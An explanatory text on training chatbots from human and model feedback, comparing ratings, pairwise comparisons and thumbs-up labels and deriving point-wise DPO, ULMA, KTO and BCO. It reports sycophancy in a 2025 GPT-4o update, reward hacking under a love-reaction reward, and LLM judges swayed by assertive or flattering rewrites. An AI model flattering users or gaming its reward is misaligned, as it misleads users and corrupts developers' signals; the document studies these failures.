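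Shah and colleagues used three of their tasks to study cases between these limits. They repeatedly drew five people from each group and estimated the true values from their judgements. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 with scores to 0.168, and reduced it for piano notes from 0.508 to 0.444. Scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the error rates had been similar. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Developers rarely have known answers for open-ended prompts, but they can measure how often annotators disagree, as Shah and colleagues did for taglines.

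### Disagreement between people who compare

Comparing answers removes the effect of a rater's tendency to score high or low, but carelessness and differences in taste remain. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues (2023) in which two people comparing the same answers agreed about 63 per cent of the time when ties were allowed, and about 81 per cent of the time on pairs where both chose a winner. If all those pairs were equally hard, 81 per cent agreement would mean that each person chose the more popular answer about 89 per cent of the time. Song reports that agreement is often too low on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits how much a reward model can learn from people's judgements.

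Developers often hide this disagreement by taking a majority vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that DPO then treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote, and they propose a three-step remedy.

1. Estimate, for each annotator, how often they choose the first response, the second or a tie when each of these is the true preference. The true preferences are unknown, so the algorithm alternates between inferring them from the annotators' current reliability and updating the reliability.
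2. Use the most probable true preference as the label, and drop probable ties.
3. Multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight that rises with the agreement among reliable annotators.

The weight stays between one half and one, so an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. The method also works with ratings if the same annotator scored both responses, because it first reduces the two scores to a preference. Its main weakness is that it assumes one true preference per pair, so an annotator with consistent but unusual tastes will look unreliable and the algorithm will give their votes less influence.

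### Rating and comparing the same answers

The tasks that Shah and colleagues used had little to do with chatbots. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. One group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item. The researchers combined the labels of three workers per item, converted the ratings into preferences, and checked for 500 pairs whether the two formats gave the same result.

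| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% |
| Equal by ratings, a winner by comparison | 27.5% |
| A winner by ratings, equal by comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4 per cent of the pairs. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is less serious than producing opposite winners. The two formats produced opposite winners on 14.2 per cent of all pairs, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. Even so, the agreement is weak. The formats matched on 40.6 per cent of pairs, compared with the roughly 33 per cent expected by chance if they had been unrelated but had produced the same totals of wins and ties.

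Some of the disagreement must come from differences between people, since different workers did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also had one language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, do both, and its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58 per cent of about 42,000 pairs. Only 8.9 per cent were reversals. Again, most of the mismatches involved ties, which were especially common because the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the model's choice.

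Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons came from close pairs. When the two methods picked opposite winners, the scores were closer on average than when they picked the same one. Workers' written explanations also suggest that the format can change what people pay attention to. In one example, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who rated them separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

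Scoring two answers side by side doesn't produce the same labels as scoring them separately. Bansal and colleagues found that the order from side-by-side scores disagreed with the separate ratings on 58 per cent of 500 pairs. HelpSteer2's back-to-back scores may therefore be closer to pairwise data than their point-wise format suggests.

The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings by GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on 46,500 comparisons by the same model. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that Alpaca-7B had generated for each of 553 new prompts. Human workers judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons.

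| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to picking one of Alpaca's answers at random. Comparison data looks twice as good as ratings when people evaluate answers by comparing them, and very slightly worse when they evaluate by rating. Differences in training loss don't fully explain this mismatch, because it persisted when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs before training. An experiment that trains one model on ratings and another on pairs may therefore favor the pairs if it counts wins in comparisons. Most published tests of alignment methods use comparisons, made by people or language models.

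### Language models as judges

Language models produce many labels in recent training sets, including the GPT-4 scores behind UltraFeedback Binarized. Studies of language models as judges can run tests that would be too expensive with people, such as asking for the same judgement 50 times. They show how the feedback format affects a model's judgements, but people may behave differently.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant features of an answer sway the judge, using four open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters as judges. On one set of prompts, the judges had to assess only whether an answer followed formatting rules that a program could check. The researchers made compliant answers more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any of the rules. The judges gave the original and the rewritten answer the same score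 in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. When they compared the two, they called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent, although the instructions allowed ties.

Tripathi and colleagues then used pairs of real chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench and rewrote the answer the judge had ranked lower in each pair. They changed its tone but kept its content, including any mistakes. This reversed about 35 per cent of the pairwise verdicts and 9 per cent of the verdicts based on scores. In a further test, they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. Those chatbots climbed sharply in the ranking based on comparisons, while the ranking based on scores changed less.

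The judges were harder to distract when they scored answers separately, but this doesn't seem to be because they gave almost every answer the same score. When one answer broke a formatting rule, they usually found the better one with either method. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when that answer had broken only one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of scores.

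Comparisons can also contradict one another. On UltraFeedback, Tripathi and colleagues looked for sets of three answers in which a judge preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, but didn't prefer the first to the third. They found this in 10.8 per cent of cases when the judge was an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6 per cent when it was a 70-billion-parameter one. Scoring each answer separately can't produce a cycle of preferences, because numbers always have an order. For the same reason, no single reward function can reproduce one.

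Forcing a choice between similar answers also makes small differences look decisive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, repeating every judgement 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of the pairwise verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and for about a quarter of the pairs more than 20 per cent did. When the models scored the answers from 1 to 10, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan chose the pairs to be close, so ordinary pairs would give steadier results. The scores also averaged more than 9, so they had little room to differ.

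Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a strong advantage for comparisons. He studied how well judges can rank whole chatbots, using 350,000 judgements. A judge's general strictness does no harm here, because every chatbot faces the same judge. The trouble comes from a judge's particular liking for some chatbots, which other judges don't share. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between chatbots and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance from these likings, the reliability of a ranking by one judge approaches

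$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

as the number of prompts grows. More prompts can't raise it further, though more judges can. When the judges scored answers to MT-Bench prompts from 0 to 5, this limit was 0.80 for six current judge models and 0.60 for a panel of nine that included a deliberately weak one. When judges compared answers instead, it was 0.986.

This doesn't contradict Tripathi and colleagues, because Anand measured whether judges agree, not whether they are right. If a confident tone sways every judge, their comparisons will agree closely and all contain the same mistake. Anand also found that a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Developers can correct for this by asking for every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

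Better instructions made the judge's scores much more reliable. When Anand replaced his general scoring instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and include reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. A poor result for ratings may therefore reflect a vague scale, which a developer can fix without switching to pairwise comparisons.

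### What a user's thumb measures

Annotators and model judges label whatever a developer gives them, while chatbot users choose what to label and usually have no instructions. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is therefore a different kind of measurement from a paid annotator's binary label, even though the two look the same in a dataset.

The rater-offset model still applies, with the offset acting as a personal threshold. Suppose a user is satisfied when quality plus offset plus noise exceeds some fixed level. With the standard deviations used earlier, an answer whose quality is one point above that level satisfies 76 per cent of users. Different users typically rate different answers, so their offsets don't cancel. Subtracting each user's average rating doesn't help either when a user has clicked only once.

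The users who click may also differ from those who don't. Let p be the share of users whom an answer satisfies, $c_+$ the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and $c_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. Among the clicks,

$$\log \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \log \frac{c_+}{c_-}.$$

Suppose 1,000 people see an answer and 800 are satisfied. If 1 per cent of the satisfied users and 5 per cent of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the developer receives 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. More than half of the ratings are negative, although 80 per cent of users were satisfied.

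This bias is harmless if the developer uses the log-odds of a thumbs-up as the reward and $c_+/c_-$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The last term is then a shift b(x) that depends only on the prompt, so it leaves the ideal policy unchanged. But the style of an answer may affect who clicks. If flattery makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, a flattering answer gains log 2, or about 0.69, in reward without satisfying any more users. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would then raise its probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, relative to a plain answer that satisfies just as many people.

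The share of thumbs-down labels depends on how good the answers are and how readily people complain. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, a chatbot that satisfies 95 per cent of them gets one thumbs-down for every 19 thumbs-up. Paid annotators also give mostly positive labels. Those in Bansal and colleagues' study scored about 80 per cent of Alpaca's answers above 4 out of 7, even though Alpaca was a weak model by later standards. As a model improves, its users supply fewer examples of failure. Losses designed for binary labels, such as KTO and BCO, have to handle this imbalance.

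Even a sincere rating may not reflect an answer's quality. A user may like an answer because it is correct, because it is friendly or because it agrees with them, and a user who asked about an unfamiliar subject may be unable to notice a mistake. OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

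OpenAI explained the problem after the fact and didn't report training the same model without the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company thought that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. Its account does give some evidence that comparing models on users' reactions can miss the fault too. Before the release, OpenAI had compared the new model with the old one on a small group of users, who seemed to like the new one, although some of the company's expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off.

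In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict the probability that a chatbot's answer would receive a "love" reaction, an optional emoji that users can attach to it. This probability depends on both how many users like the answer and how many of those users react. An answer that a user liked but didn't react to therefore gets the same label as one the user disliked. The team used this reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety, and love reactions rose by 28 per cent in a live test.

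That increase shows that the reward model had learned what makes people react, but not that the answers improved, because the test measured the same behavior that the training rewarded. Han and colleagues also report reward hacking, in which a policy earns more reward without doing what the developer wanted, and they had to balance the love reward carefully against the others.

Only some of these faults come from the binary format. The table shows which faults a developer could fix by asking the same users for a different kind of label, and which by asking paid annotators for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

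| Fault | Scores from users | Comparisons by users | Thumbs from paid annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate and excellent answers get the same label | Fixed | Fixed for the pair compared | Remains |
| People have different thresholds | Remains | Fixed | Smaller with shared guidelines |
| Only some people respond | Remains | Remains | Fixed |
| People reward flattery or miss mistakes | Remains | Remains | Smaller with instructions and time to check |

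## Point-wise DPO, a training loss for single rated responses

Cai and colleagues propose two losses that let a developer train directly on thumbs and scores, without making pairs. Point-wise DPO adapts the derivation of DPO to single labelled responses. ULMA (Unified Language Model Alignment) keeps half of that loss and replaces the other half with supervised fine-tuning.

### From a thumbs-up to a loss

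The derivation follows DPO's three steps but starts from a different assumption about how people label.

**Step 1.** Let z be 1 if the label is good and 0 if it is bad. The Bradley-Terry model covers only choices between two responses, so Cai and colleagues assume instead that

$$P(z = 1 \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x, y)\big).$$

The reward is now the log-odds of a thumbs-up. A response with reward 0 gets a thumbs-up half the time, and one with reward 2.2 gets it 90 per cent of the time.

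**Step 2.** Choose the reward that makes the observed labels most probable. This means minimising the cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting examples into two classes:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[z \log \sigma(r(x,y)) + (1 - z) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r(x,y))\big)\big].$$

**Step 3.** Replace the reward with its expression in terms of the policy, as in DPO. Writing $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ for the implicit reward gives the loss of point-wise DPO:

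$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[z \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta + \beta \log Z(x)\big) + (1 - z)\log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta + \beta \log Z(x)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

For a good response, the point-wise DPO loss is −log σ(r̂ + β log Z(x)). DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(r̂ of the winner − r̂ of the loser). The two have the same form, with −β log Z(x) in place of the loser's implicit reward. Point-wise DPO therefore compares each response with a fixed threshold for its prompt instead of with another response.

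The height of that bar depends on the level of the reward, which is no longer arbitrary. If the three rice answers have rewards of 4, 3 and 0, people give them a thumbs-up 98, 95 and 50 per cent of the time. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the comparisons between the answers unchanged, but it lowers these figures to 73, 50 and 5 per cent.

For continuous labels, Cai and colleagues treat the score itself as the reward and use the squared error. The same substitution gives

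$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(z - \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

The size of the scores now matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, so a developer has to choose the scale and β together. Cai and colleagues add that squared error isn't always a good choice, and suggest turning some scores into binary labels or combining both losses.

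### How the updates differ from DPO's

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. In supervised fine-tuning on a response y, each step follows ∇ log π(y | x), the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. Point-wise DPO with binary labels uses the same direction with a weight in front:

$$\beta\,\Big(z - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)\big)\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

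The bracket is the label minus the predicted probability of a good label. A good response gets a positive weight, β(1 − σ), and a bad response gets a negative weight, −βσ. Each weight shrinks toward zero as the model learns to predict the response's label. One passage in the paper's text swaps the two weights, and its reward-model loss has σ(1 − r) where 1 − σ(r) is correct.

With the squared error, the weight is 2β times the difference between the score and the predicted reward. It changes sign when the predicted reward exceeds the score, and training then makes the response less likely, even if it has the top score.

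DPO's step for a pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

Here the good and the bad response have the same weight, which depends only on the gap between them. The table compares the sizes of the weights for a good and a bad response to the same prompt, omitting the common factor β and setting Z(x) to 1.

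| Implicit reward, good answer | Implicit reward, bad answer | DPO, both answers | Point-wise DPO, good answer | Point-wise DPO, bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

In the second row, both answers are more likely than they were under the reference model. DPO gives this pair relatively little weight because the answers are already in the right order, while point-wise DPO puts most of its weight on making the bad answer less likely. In the third row, both answers are less likely than under the reference model, and point-wise DPO mainly makes the good one more likely. DPO gives the pairs in both rows the same weight.

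These weights change slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, the value Cai and colleagues use in their main experiments, the weight on a good response starts at half of β and falls to a quarter of β only when the response has become 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely as under the reference model. Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, a 100-token response needs only an average increase of about 12 per cent per token to reach that ratio. Until the weight has fallen that far, point-wise DPO on good responses is close to supervised fine-tuning with a smaller step.

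### ULMA treats good and bad responses differently

Because good and bad responses contribute separately to the loss, a developer can change the loss for one kind without affecting the other. Cai and colleagues argue that a good response shows the model what to write, so most of the probability should go to it. They argue that a bad response is only one of many the model should avoid, and pushing its probability down too hard may make other bad responses more likely. Cai and colleagues also expect good examples to be of relatively high quality and bad ones to be noisier.

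ULMA therefore uses plain fine-tuning on good responses and keeps the point-wise DPO loss for bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ULMA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[z \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + (1 - z) \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta + \beta \log Z(x)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Cai and colleagues describe ULMA as removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model on good responses and keeping it on bad ones. This also increases the weight of good responses relative to bad ones. At the start of training, with β = 0.1 and Z(x) = 1, point-wise DPO gives every response a weight of 0.05, while ULMA gives good responses a weight of 1, twenty times the weight of bad ones. For the red-team transcripts, which have scores instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, Cai and colleagues fine-tune on the failed attacks and apply the squared error to the scored transcripts.

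There is a strong case for keeping the penalty on bad responses, because the simplest alternative fails badly. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how to make a model forget part of its training data, such as biographies of fictitious authors. The simplest method is to reverse fine-tuning by minimising log π(y | x). This loss has no lower limit, and its push against a response doesn't weaken once the response is improbable. In their tests, the model trained this way soon wrote gibberish.

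Their own loss for an unwanted response is −(2/β) log σ(−r̂), which is the point-wise DPO term for bad responses with Z(x) = 1, multiplied by 2/β. It gives a response less weight as the response becomes less probable, and they prove that the drift toward collapse is exponentially slower than with reversed fine-tuning. They got their best results by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the data the model should keep, which makes the method much like ULMA. This combination gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the biographies, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. The protection against collapse depends on β, because the loss approaches reversed fine-tuning as β approaches zero.

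DPO training also gives some reason to treat good and bad responses differently. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split each DPO update into the half from good responses and the half from bad ones, and measured whether each half made the finished model's responses more or less likely. On prompts like those in training, the good half contributed most to making those responses more likely. On prompts from a related dataset, the bad half at first made them less likely and later made them more likely. Wang and colleagues improved several training methods by varying the strength of the two halves over time, which is easy to do with a loss that weights them separately.

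Plain fine-tuning on good responses did better than the point-wise DPO loss in Cai and colleagues' own tests, but it is riskier because the weight on a good response never shrinks, even if its label is wrong. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up because they enjoyed being flattered, which is a weak reason to imitate the answer. Plain fine-tuning also trains the model to copy the good responses in the dataset rather than to approach the ideal policy, as DPO is meant to do.

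### Why Z(x) no longer drops out

Both losses still contain Z(x), which cancelled in DPO. It may seem that the policy determines its value, since Z(x) is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses. But putting the substituted reward into that sum gives

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, Z(x) = Z(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = Z(x).$$

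The equation holds for every policy and every positive value of Z(x), so it does not determine either of them. Z(x) is a separate unknown for each prompt and represents the level of the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO in effect sets this unknown to 1. Among all the rewards that differ only by a shift b(x), DPO picks the one for which Z(x) = 1. With pairs the choice is free, because the shift cancels. With thumbs it isn't free, because different levels predict different shares of good labels. Setting Z(x) to 1 then requires

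$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1.$$

If every response to a prompt has a positive reward, every exponential is greater than 1, and so is their weighted average, Z(x). A point-wise loss that sets Z(x) = 1 therefore cannot represent a prompt for which every answer is more likely than not to get a thumbs-up.

The older, two-stage approach doesn't have this problem. A developer can train a reward model on single labels, by classification or regression, and then use reinforcement learning. The reward model learns the level, which then has no effect on the best policy in the second stage. Point-wise DPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, but it has no component that learns the level. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) also concludes that training on single responses has to learn the partition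 function explicitly.

The missing term also has a useful interpretation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes a proof that β log Z(x) is the highest value the training objective can reach on a prompt:

$$\beta \log Z(x) = \max_\pi \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

β log Z(x) lies between the reference model's average reward, which an unchanged policy achieves with no penalty, and the maximum available reward. When β is small, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is small, so the value is close to the maximum. For example, if one in a hundred of the reference model's responses has a reward of at least 3, then β log Z(x) at β = 0.1 is at least 3 − 0.1 × log 100, or 2.54, however bad the other responses are.

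### Testing the approximation Z(x) = 1

Cai and colleagues set Z(x) to 1 in their experiments. They justify this with a first-order expansion, which replaces $e^t$ with 1 + t:

$$Z(x) \approx \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(1 + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] \approx 1.$$

The first step requires the rewards to be small compared with β, and the last step requires the reference model's average reward to be zero on each prompt.

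The argument comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to one token at a time. Instead of a reward, the paper uses the advantage, which measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Both conditions are easier to meet in that setting, because advantages average zero by definition, at least for the policy that produced the text, and a single token's advantage can be small. The method outperformed PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose, so the approximation seems to have done little harm in that setting.

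Cai and colleagues apply the same argument to the reward of a whole response. An average reward of zero is only a convention for comparisons, but for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings it means that the average log-odds of a thumbs-up is zero on every prompt, which need not be true of real users. Raw scores from 0 to 4 don't average zero either, unless the developer first subtracts the average for each prompt.

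The condition that rewards be small fails even in a mild example. A prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of +0.5 and −0.5. People give the better one a thumbs-up 62 per cent of the time and the worse one 38 per cent. The average reward is zero, so the first-order expansion gives Z(x) = 1 for every β. The table shows the true values of Z(x).

| β | Z(x) | β log Z(x) | Better answer's probability under the ideal policy |
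|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.001 | 0.01 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.12 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.22 | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 74.2 | 0.43 | 99.995% |

With β = 0.1, as in the main experiments, Z(x) is about 74, and the term that Cai and colleagues leave out is 0.43, nearly as large as the rewards. Raising β improves the approximation but also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. When the reference model's average reward is zero, as Cai and colleagues assume, the approximation is accurate only if the ideal policy is almost the same as the reference model.

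Cai and colleagues checked whether the value matters by training ULMA on the red-team data with log Z(x) set to −1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1. The results were stable, and slightly better at lower values. This suggests that small errors do little harm, but the range is narrow. At β = 0.1, it moves β log Z(x) only from −0.1 to 0.1, and the two-answer example needs log Z(x) = 4.3. A single setting for all prompts also can't show what happens when the true value varies from prompt to prompt. ULMA's loss for good responses doesn't contain Z(x), whereas point-wise DPO uses it for every response, so the check provides little evidence about point-wise DPO.

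### What happens when the level is wrong

Leaving out a large term doesn't always ruin the result. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, matching the labels exactly with Z(x) = 1 would require the better answer to become 148 times as likely, giving it a probability of 74. Since no probability can exceed 1, training can only reach the best available fit. If the dataset contains equally many labels for each answer, that fit gives the better answer a probability of 99.7 per cent, which is slightly below the ideal, though few developers would notice the difference.

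The damage is greater when most answers to a prompt are good. The next table uses the rice example with β = 1, many binary labels spread evenly over the three answers, and a policy that can assign any probabilities to them. The last two columns show where training ends if the developer sets Z(x) to 1.

| Answer | Reference model | Ideal policy | Trained policy, rewards 4, 3, 0 | Trained policy, rewards 1, 0, −3 |
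|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.514 | 0.357 | 0.509 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.472 | 0.483 | 0.476 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.160 | 0.015 |

Both cases have the same reward gaps and therefore the same ideal policy. With the lower rewards, the true Z(x) is 1.06, so the approximation Z(x) = 1 works well. With the higher rewards, the true Z(x) is 21.3, and the false answer C keeps a probability of 16 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. This happens because half of C's labels are thumbs-up, and with Z(x) = 1 the model can predict that share only by keeping C as likely as it was under the reference model, even though A and B are far better. DPO would avoid this error because it uses only the reward gaps.

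Suppose an easy prompt has three correct answers, all equally good, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each gets a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time. Since no answer is better than another, the ideal policy is the reference model, and with the correct Z(x) the loss is lowest at that policy. With Z(x) = 1, the model starts by predicting a thumbs-up only half the time, so the good labels push each answer's probability up more than the bad labels push it down. But the three probabilities must sum to one, so they can't all rise. At β = 0.1, if the dataset has equally many labels for each answer, training ends with about a third of the probability on each. The policy has learned how often the answers appear in the dataset, which is unrelated to their quality. A fourth answer, just as good but missing from the dataset, would lose nearly all its probability.

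The result can be worse for a prompt on which every answer is equally bad. If each of the three answers gets a thumbs-up only 10 per cent of the time, the loss pushes every answer down, but their probabilities must still add up to one. In this example, probability moves to the answer that was already the most likely, until the model gives almost nothing else. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Ren and Sutherland, which found that a single update pushing down one response also tends to move probability to alternatives that were already likely. With the correct Z(x), the policy would not change.

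How much these errors matter depends on where the labelled responses come from. *DISA* (2026) proves this for the squared-error loss. If Z(x) is exact, the ideal policy is the only minimum for any fixed way of sampling responses that gives every response some chance of appearing. If Z(x) is wrong by an amount that depends only on the prompt, the average update at the ideal policy is still zero when the current policy generates the responses, because the unwanted pushes cancel. Thumbs and scores usually come from a dataset collected before training, as in Cai and colleagues' experiments, so this protection is missing.

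Some of their data avoided the problem in another way. According to the code repository *Unified-Language-Model-Alignment*, they made point-wise labels out of pairs by giving each preferred response a 1 and each rejected response a 0. Every prompt then has one good and one bad label, which makes an average reward near zero much more plausible. However, a 0 then means only "worse than the other answer", even when both answers are excellent. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels aren't guaranteed to balance like this. If a chatbot satisfies most of its users, many prompts will have almost only thumbs-up labels, and for these a developer needs some estimate of the level. Later methods estimate the level from the data, learn it alongside the policy or, as in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), transform the rewards so that Z(x) has a known value.

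## Learning from good and bad labels with KTO and BCO

Point-wise DPO compares each response with a threshold, −β log Z(x), which is unknown and varies by prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which both train on single responses labelled good or bad, replace this threshold with a number computed from the training batch.

### KTO's reference point

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. KTO applies this idea to responses, with the implicit reward in place of money. Computing the training loss for a labelled response takes four steps.

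1. Compute the response's implicit reward $\hat r$, as in DPO.
2. Subtract the reference point $\beta z_0$, where $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model. This makes $\beta z_0$ the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses.
3. Turn the result into a value v with the logistic function. For a good response, $v = \lambda_D\,\sigma(\hat r - \beta z_0)$. For a bad one, $v = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta z_0 - \hat r)$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count.
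4. Minimise the average of $\lambda - v$, using the weight that matches the label.

If KTO knew the exact $z_0$ for every prompt, Z(x) would cancel. Under the ideal policy, each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by β log Z(x), and so is their average. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta z_0(x) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

The policy's average response thus takes the place of the losing response in DPO. In the rice example with β = 1, $z_0$ is about 0.41, and the shifted rewards of A, B and C are 0.53, −0.47 and −3.47. B falls below the reference point because the policy's average response is slightly better, even though 95 per cent of people would give B a thumbs-up.

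Finding the exact $z_0$ would mean drawing many responses from the policy for every prompt, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the text in the batch. It matches each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response, and computes

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

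The question about freezing rice might therefore be paired with an answer about tax returns. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching responses because people often chose them for being especially good or bad, which makes their implicit rewards unusually large. All m examples share the estimate, which is treated as a fixed number during training. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but removing it when training a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the model's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

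### BCO's shift and its link to DPO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, keep the cross-entropy loss of point-wise DPO and subtract a shift δ from the implicit reward. A good response has the loss −log σ(r̂ − δ), and a bad one has −log σ(δ − r̂), so −δ takes the place of β log Z(x). The shift is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the two classes:

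$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\hat r]\Big).$$

To keep δ steady, BCO uses a running average that gives recent batches more weight.

The formula comes from an argument about DPO. Let a be the implicit reward of a good response and b that of a bad one. Then

$$\big(1 + e^{-(a-\delta)}\big)\big(1 + e^{\,b-\delta}\big) = 1 + e^{-(a-b)} + e^{-(a-\delta)} + e^{\,b-\delta}.$$

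The logarithm of the left side is BCO's loss for the two responses, and the logarithm of $1 + e^{-(a-b)}$ is DPO's loss for the pair. The last two terms are positive, and their sum is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. BCO's loss is therefore always higher than DPO's, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss.

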